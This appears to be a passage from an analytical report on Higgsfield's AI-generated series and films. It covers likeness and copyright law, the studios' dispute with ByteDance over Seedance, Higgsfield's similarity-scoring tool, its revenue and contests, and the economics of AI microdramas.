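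This rule would matter to *The Cully Hill Boys* if the four men really "signed over IP rights", as Boykey Sidley put it. A court applying either state's law could refuse to enforce such a broad contract against a man who had no lawyer or union. It could still enforce the same broad term against a former UFC champion, who probably had a lawyer. The rule would most help someone like the Chinese actress Dai Zongqi, who was handed a standard agreement, but it doesn't apply in China. It doesn't affect Arena Zero if every face in the pilot was invented.

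New York has required labels on some AI advertising since 9 June 2026. An advertisement shown to people in the state must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). This applies wherever the advertiser is based. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The duty applies even if the advertisement misleads nobody (Croke Fairchild, *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026). The law doesn't expressly let private individuals sue, so the state's attorney general would probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*.

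The law does not require a label on a film or series, and it exempts advertisements for such works if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. A trailer for Arena Zero would need no label. But if Higgsfield used a clip of the hero to sell subscriptions, the advertisement would be for software, and the exemption probably wouldn't apply. An AI version of Adesanya in the same advertisement would need no label under this law because he is a real person. The rule matters most to Higgsfield's marketing customers, who could put an invented Soul Cast face in an advertisement.

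California had a similar bill pending when New York's law took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff. New York's governor had also signed a companion law expanding protection for the likenesses of dead people (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026), but it doesn't affect the four living men in *The Cully Hill Boys*.

### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has been considering the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a licensable federal property right in their own voice and visual likeness, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Anyone who produced or distributed an unauthorised digital replica could be liable (Donaldson, 2026). The right would also protect families after a person's death, according to the Office of Representative María Salazar, one of the bill's sponsors.

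The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act unanimously on 18 June 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced in *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The last step listed in LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) is the committee's order to send an amended version to the full Senate. The bill has no legal force unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. Despite the unanimous vote, three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns, and the Democrat Alex Padilla noted the obligations the bill would place on online platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026).

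If the bill became law, Higgsfield would need valid licences to use the four men's likenesses, and a claim against an unlicensed film would no longer depend on differences between state laws. The bill would not normally cover Arena Zero's invented faces. It could matter more if Higgsfield opened Original Series to outside pilots, because the company would then be distributing replicas made by others.

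### Who owns an AI-made episode

US copyright protects only what a human has created. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. Higgsfield's films have human writers, directors and editors, so their protection depends on which parts those people created, a harder question than the one in *Thaler*.

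In a January 2025 report on AI and copyrightability, the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the result. Writing longer prompts or repeating them does not change this. The office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, because it produces more results to choose from without giving the user more control over any one of them. It had already refused to register an image that took the artist Jason Allen at least 624 prompts, because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

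The 5,000 generations behind *Arena Zero* are unlikely to make its images protectable by copyright. Mashrabov's remark that making *Hell Grind* felt like playing a slot machine would not help a copyright claim for that film. Its 3,000-word prompts may be protected as writing, but that protection doesn't extend to the resulting shots.

Copyright covers human writing, human changes to the generated material, and a sufficiently creative selection and arrangement of it. In 2023 the US Copyright Office protected the text of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from the AI generator Midjourney, and the author's arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images. Users can also keep rights in their own drawing or photograph where it remains visible in the output.

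On that basis, Arena Zero's script and edit are probably protected, but many of its individual shots are not. Copying the whole episode would infringe, but copying one unaltered shot of the hero might not. Protection for the images in *The Cully Hill Boys* is similarly weak, but the human contribution to its script is clearer, and Semafor described an "authorial voice" in the writing. A rival who reused the plot and dialogue with different pictures could still infringe the copyright in Planagan's screenplay.

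Adesanya could sue an advertiser that copied his face from the film, whether or not copyright protects the shot. The invented hero of Arena Zero has no such right. Higgsfield sells a $5 reservation for a Soul Cast face, which can stop other customers from using it on the platform but doesn't bind an outsider who generates a similar face elsewhere. A real face may therefore be worth paying for partly because it is harder for others to copy legally.

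### Opponents from other fictional universes

Arena Zero's opponents are described as coming from other fictional universes, which could mean that the makers borrowed famous characters or only that they invented fighters in several styles. Higgsfield's plot summary names none of the opponents. Gadgetbyte Nepal's reviewer compared the episode with *Thor: Ragnarok* but is not known to have recognised a character from the film. There is no good evidence that the pilot copied a protected character, but a careful viewing by someone who knows the likely sources would be a better test.

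*Arena Zero*, like *Thor: Ragnarok*, sends its hero to fight in an arena on a strange world, but copyright does not protect a premise this general. It can protect a distinctive character, including the character's appearance. A producer can infringe without naming the character in a prompt or intending to copy it, because a model trained on pictures of the character may reproduce it anyway.

The licences for *The Cully Hill Boys* don't remove this risk, because Adesanya can license his own face but can't give Higgsfield permission to dress him as a superhero that someone else owns.

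### The studios and Seedance

This risk became an open dispute in February 2026, when ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0. A generated clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop soon went viral. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major studios, sent one too, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The MPA included examples of copied characters and asked ByteDance to list its remedies in writing by 27 February.

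ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards. SpaceDaily reported that the actors' union complained separately about the unauthorised use of members' voices and likenesses. The Cruise and Pitt clip illustrates the difference between the two complaints, because the actors have rights in their faces, while a studio has rights in the films and characters.

Higgsfield had a stake in the outcome because it sold access to Seedance and had used it to make *Hell Grind* and possibly *Arena Zero*. The studios objected to copies of their characters and films. Seedance can produce such copies, but *Hell Grind* could still contain none, so the dispute doesn't mean that everything made with Seedance infringes.

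On 17 August, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding. It covers video and image models offered through services including TikTok, the editing app CapCut and ByteDance's creative platform Dreamina, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). Seedance 2.5 already had stronger protections. The two sides did not readily share specific details, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, so outsiders can't judge how well the safeguards work.

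The agreement is a truce over safeguards, and the announcement did not include a licence to use studio characters or a ruling on existing clips. It is also unclear how far the agreement covers companies that resell the models. Higgsfield's customers, who use Seedance 2.5 through Cinema Studio, probably get any protections ByteDance built into the model itself, but perhaps not filters it applies only in its own apps.

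A lawsuit against Midjourney could matter more for Higgsfield's own liability, because both companies sell tools whose users decide what to generate. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are suing Midjourney, which has asked the court to narrow the case, citing a Supreme Court ruling in March that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

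ByteDance faces another lawsuit over how it trained its models. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reports that in October the company failed to escape claims that it wrongly scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo. Because the suit concerns training data, it could succeed even if none of the model's output resembled the videos.

### A similarity score

In March 2026, a month after the letters to ByteDance, Higgsfield introduced a tool called Similarity Scoring for customers on its team plan. It compares the frames and sound of a finished clip with known patterns. If it finds a possible match, it reports what the clip resembles, where the resemblance occurs and its strength as a percentage. The categories include fictional characters, actors, logos, film shots, music and a director's general style. The tool doesn't block clips, so the customer decides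 whether to publish.

Higgsfield reported that its tool was 86.6% accurate on video, against 48.5% for a "leading third-party alternative" that it did not name. It said its tool flagged incorrect similarities 13.3% of the time, against 73.8% for the rival. Higgsfield's own research team ran the test on a mixture of AI-generated and reference clips. To interpret the result, a customer would need to know how many clips there were, who chose them and how the team decided which ones really matched. The rival's score is worse than tossing a coin for each clip, which could mean that it is a poor tool or that the test didn't suit it.

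Even if the figures hold up, someone would still have to review the tool's results. Suppose Arena Zero has 200 shots, ten of which closely resemble something protected. If 13.3% is the share of harmless clips that the tool wrongly flags, the overall accuracy implies that it catches roughly 86% of the real matches. It would find about nine of the ten, miss the other, and wrongly flag about 25 of the 190 harmless shots. The reviewer would have to examine about 34 shots, nearly three-quarters of them false alarms.

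A score also doesn't establish permission to use a face or character, which only its owner can give. A perfect detector would give the leads of *The Cully Hill Boys* very high likeness scores because they are supposed to look like Adesanya, Jackson, N3on and Kiatipis, but the film can use their faces because the men agreed. An opponent in Arena Zero could get a low score and still infringe if it copied a character that the tool had no data on. A high score for style may be legally harmless, since copyright does not generally protect a director's style. A producer can use the tool to choose which shots to show a lawyer.

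## What the series did for Higgsfield's business, August to December 2026

In August 2026 Higgsfield raised $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, more than four times its valuation earlier in the year. By then it had released *Arena Zero*, *Zephyr* and two feature films. The evidence suggests that these productions helped the company more by demonstrating its video tools and selling subscriptions than by earning income from viewers, although Higgsfield has not published how many customers the films brought in.

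### Revenue and customers

Higgsfield claimed an annual revenue run rate of $300 million in April, according to BriefGlance's *Higgsfield Launches Crowdsourced AI TV Series, Disrupting Traditional Content Development*, a summary of the Arena Zero press release. That was up from $200 million at the time of its previous funding. When it announced the new investment on 17 August, Higgsfield (2026) put the figure at $700 million, or about $58 million a month. Some of this revenue goes to the companies whose models Higgsfield resells, and the company did not disclose a profit.

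The run rate therefore rose by $400 million in the four months after the press release, much faster than before. The films may have helped, but Higgsfield's customers also got access to Seedance 2.0 that spring, and in May the company launched Supercomputer, an AI agent that automates making videos with several scenes. Higgsfield named such agents as a primary driver of its growth, with 42 times as many users in August as three months earlier. It mentioned its films only as teaching material.

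Higgsfield also reported more than 30 million users. $700 million a year works out to about $23 per user, so most probably pay nothing. Higgsfield counted 390 of the 500 largest American companies as customers but did not explain whether that means a company-wide contract or one employee with an account.

In Journal du Net's interview *Alex Mashrabov (Higgsfield)* (2026), the chief executive said that commercial projects made up more than 70% of activity on the platform. The site summarised this as 70% of the company's business, but the share of revenue could be different. Reuters had reported earlier in the year that social media marketers alone accounted for about 85% of use. The lower figure may reflect a wider mix of customers or a different way of counting. The remaining 30% also consists of people making videos with the tools, so it isn't evidence of a paying audience.

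Mashrabov described two typical customers: medium-sized creative teams that collaborate remotely, and social media managers who need new posts and advertisements every day. He argued that a marketing manager has no time to learn to write 3,000-word prompts like those for *Hell Grind*, so Higgsfield's job is to hide that complexity.

The films would not have to attract many customers to pay for themselves. *Hell Grind* and *The Cully Hill Boys* together cost $2.5 million, by Higgsfield's account. If they accounted for 1% of the $400 million increase, they would bring in $4 million a year, though part of that would go to the model developers. Earning $2.5 million from advertising would be much harder, because it would take 500 million views at an assumed $5 per thousand.

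### Looking for income from viewers

There is no public evidence that Higgsfield has earned a significant amount from people watching its productions. It has not announced ticket sales, a viewing fee or a sale to a broadcaster or streaming service. It may earn some advertising money from YouTube, but it has not reported any. In August it told investors and the press that it would spend the $400 million on research, infrastructure, hiring and sales. It did not mention producing series.

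*Hell Grind* came closest to an ordinary release. Distributors took an interest after one screening in Moscow in June, and a cinema release was possible, according to Российская газета's *В Москве состоялся показ фильма из Канн, полностью созданного нейросетью* (2026). The newspaper did not report a sale.

Another AI film did reach paying audiences. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction feature with entirely AI-generated images, opened in Los Angeles on 4 December for a week, with a wider American release planned for 22 January 2027. Its director, Zack London, makes online videos as Gossip Goblin. Life.ru's *Камера, мотор, нейросеть* (2026), relaying a CBS News report, described it as the first film of its kind to get a large cinema release. A team of 31 worked on it for about a year, and people wrote the script, performed the voices and made the music. There were no box-office figures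 yet, so it was too early to say whether audiences would pay for AI films.

Higgsfield let anyone open the project files of *Hell Grind* and *The Cully Hill Boys* in its workspace for free. A studio that hoped to make money from its characters would have good reason to keep those files private, since they make the characters easier to copy, but publishing them makes sense for a company that wants people to use its workspace. Higgsfield probably asked viewers to register for the second episode of *Hell Grind* for the same reason.

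The strongest evidence that Higgsfield is an entertainment company is its list of investors. They include the venture arm of Liberty Global, a telecoms and media group, and Smash Capital, whose co-founder Kevin Mayer is a former Disney executive. But Mayer praised Higgsfield for "empowering storytellers", which is praise for a toolmaker, and Patton reported that the company doesn't claim to be a film studio.

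### The Global Film Festival

Higgsfield's largest contest, the Higgsfield Global Film Festival, opened on 10 August. It offered $1 million in cash for short films of at least three minutes. The top three films would receive $500,000, $200,000 and $100,000, the audience's favourite $100,000, and ten honourable mentions $10,000 each. The jury included the Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull, whom Higgsfield promoted as "the man who invented 3D graphics", according to Lang (2026), in *Pixar Co-Founder Ed Catmull Joins Jury For GenAI Film Competition*.

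Tóth (2026) reported in *67 ezer nevezésből jutott döntőbe egy magyar AI-film egy nemzetközi filmfesztiválon* that the contest drew 67,223 entries from 176 countries, and that 126 entries reached the final. That is nearly eight times as many entries as the Action Contest received in March. The prize money came to about $15 per entry, compared with $57 in March.

Higgsfield got a great deal of publicity for that money. Entrants had to generate all their AI images and video in Cinema Studio, add Higgsfield's watermark and post the finished film publicly on social media. They kept their copyright, but all of them, winners or not, gave Higgsfield a permanent, royalty-free licence to use their films in its marketing, including paid advertisements. If all 67,223 entries met the three-minute minimum, they total more than 3,300 hours.

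After the deadline, Higgsfield opened every eligible project to the public, including its prompts, discarded generations and other assets. This helps people learning the craft and reveals far more about how the films were made than Higgsfield ever published about Arena Zero. It also helps sell the product. *Higgsfield’s US$1M film festival turns creators into its next growth channel*, published by the marketing site ContentGrip, concluded that Higgsfield was paying for "adoption, demonstration and content at the same time", and added that it was unclear whether the entrants would stay after the contest.

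The first version of the contest rules annoyed even some AI enthusiasts. Entrants had to subscribe to Higgsfield and give other users the right to reuse their projects, Creative Bloq reported on 7 August in *Pixar co-founder's new AI role is reigniting animation's biggest debate*. The site also accused the company of "specious marketing stunts", citing the Cannes screening of *Hell Grind*. By the time the contest opened three days later, Higgsfield had dropped the subscription requirement for entrants but not for voters. Later rules let other users reuse a project's prompts if its maker switched on Open-Source Mode.

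Entrants did not need a subscription, but producing a film could still be expensive. At the $0.30 per second that Higgsfield had charged for Seedance 2.0, a three-minute film would cost $270 if the maker kept one of every five seconds generated. At the rejection rate of the first part of *Hell Grind*, it would cost about $8,700. Higgsfield offered grants of up to 100,000 platform credits per project to some entrants who developed their films in public.

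Two of the festival's rules fit badly with the company's other plans. Entrants could not show any identifiable real person, even with that person's consent, which ruled out influencers who had licensed their faces and would have made *The Cully Hill Boys* ineligible. The festival also banned human voices and music, which would have excluded *Gods Don't Give Gifts* but not *Arena Zero*. Banning all real people is easier to enforce than checking thousands of consent forms, but it meant that Higgsfield's biggest event of the year did nothing to create demand for licensed faces.

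Higgsfield first planned to name the winners in early October, then extended the entry deadline from 3 to 16 September and moved the announcement to the last week of October. Voting for the audience award closed on 15 October. A search on 6 December found no list of the fourteen winners, though Higgsfield may have announced them and paid the prizes.

### The Academy and the Talent Contest

Higgsfield Academy, a free course in making AI video, opened in August. Students can study the prompts behind the company's films. Patton noted that the course was also meant to get them to use Cinema Studio. By 17 August it had drawn more than 400,000 visitors, who had completed 67,000 lessons. Some people will have completed several, so at most about one visitor in six had finished a lesson. The course was still new, however, and the visitors may benefit Higgsfield anyway if some of them subscribe.

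By 2 December Higgsfield was advertising a Talent Contest on its front page, with another $1 million in prizes for people who turn an idea into a film. Including the Action Contest and the festival, the company offered $2.5 million in prize money in 2026. That is about as much as its two features cost, and less than 0.4% of a year's revenue at the August rate.

Higgsfield and the advertising magazine Adweek ran a smaller contest aimed at Higgsfield's main customers. The first prize was $50,000 in platform credits that expire after a year. Higgsfield also invited the finalists to Brandweek, a marketing conference in Atlanta in September.

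None of these contests is known to have led to the sponsored production and place in Original Series that Higgsfield had promised in spring. The festival rules offered cash and a possible invitation to a partnership programme with credits and other benefits, but not sponsored production or a place in Original Series. The festival's marketing licence did not give Higgsfield the right to turn an entry into a series, so Higgsfield would presumably have to negotiate that with the filmmaker. The Talent Contest could still lead to a series, but Higgsfield had not announced one by early December.

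### Invented influencers and microdramas

Higgsfield also aimed its new products that autumn at people who make videos. Its front page promoted the updated tool for invented influencers, which Angelo had reported on 7 October, with the words "Build your next hype machine". Like the faces in Soul Cast, these invented influencers compete with the real ones Higgsfield had courted in April.

By 2 December Higgsfield had also added Short Drama and Shorts to its menu, both marked as new. On the same page it promoted an audio model that can produce up to six voices and translate them, which would suit a drama with several characters and viewers in different countries.

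Among forms of AI entertainment, short drama shows the clearest signs of a paying audience. *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real* (Patton, 2026) reported that companies outside the United States had released thousands of AI-generated microdramas, which were driving subscriptions and keeping customers. An hour of content cost about $20,000. The table compares this cost with the costs of Higgsfield's features and the low-cost Chinese series that Tang described, assuming that each of the series' 60 episodes lasts one to three minutes.

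| Production | Cost | Length | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI microdrama (Patton) | $20,000 | 60 minutes | $330 |
| Low-cost Chinese AI microdrama (Tang) | $30,000 | 60–180 minutes | $170–$500 |
| *Hell Grind* | $500,000 | 95 minutes | $5,300 |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | $2 million | 110 minutes | $18,200 |

*Hell Grind* cost about 16 times as much per minute as Patton's microdramas, and *The Cully Hill Boys* about 55 times as much. The format probably explains some of the difference, since flaws are harder to see on a phone than in a cinema, and microdramas need fewer crowded action scenes. At the microdrama rate, ten minutes of video, the length of *Arena Zero*, would cost about $3,300.

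Hugo Brisbois, co-founder of the French microdrama app Sweetz, said in December that filming microdramas with actors no longer made financial sense, citing better AI video and viewers' growing appetite for it (C21Media, *Sweetz co-founder claims AI economics mean live-action microdramas no longer make sense*, 2026). He has an interest in persuading investors and partners that viewers will accept the cheaper product. His claim about costs is easy to believe, but confirming the growing appetite would require figures on how many people pay for AI series and how long they stay.

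China's output doesn't provide those figures. The hundreds of thousands of AI microdramas released there in 2026 show only that companies can make them cheaply at that scale. With so many competing for attention, most could lose money even if the overall market is growing.

Higgsfield could profit from this market without finding an audience of its own, whether or not any particular series succeeds. Producers pay for the generations before they know if anyone will watch, and the app that shows the series collects the viewers' money. Higgsfield would suffer if producers went out of business or bought directly from the developers of the video models.

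### Original Series in December

On 15 October Higgsfield still linked to the section, under the name "Originals", at the end of a long menu. The link was missing on 2 December, but this is weak evidence that the section had closed, because Higgsfield had reorganised the whole menu. It had removed eight of the 17 items in that part of the menu, including the influencer tool it had promoted only weeks before, and added five new ones.

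The change suggests that the section had become a low priority. In December the company used its most prominent space to advertise an audio model, a cloud computer, an editing tool and the Talent Contest. It had not announced the closure of Original Series or a new pilot for it.
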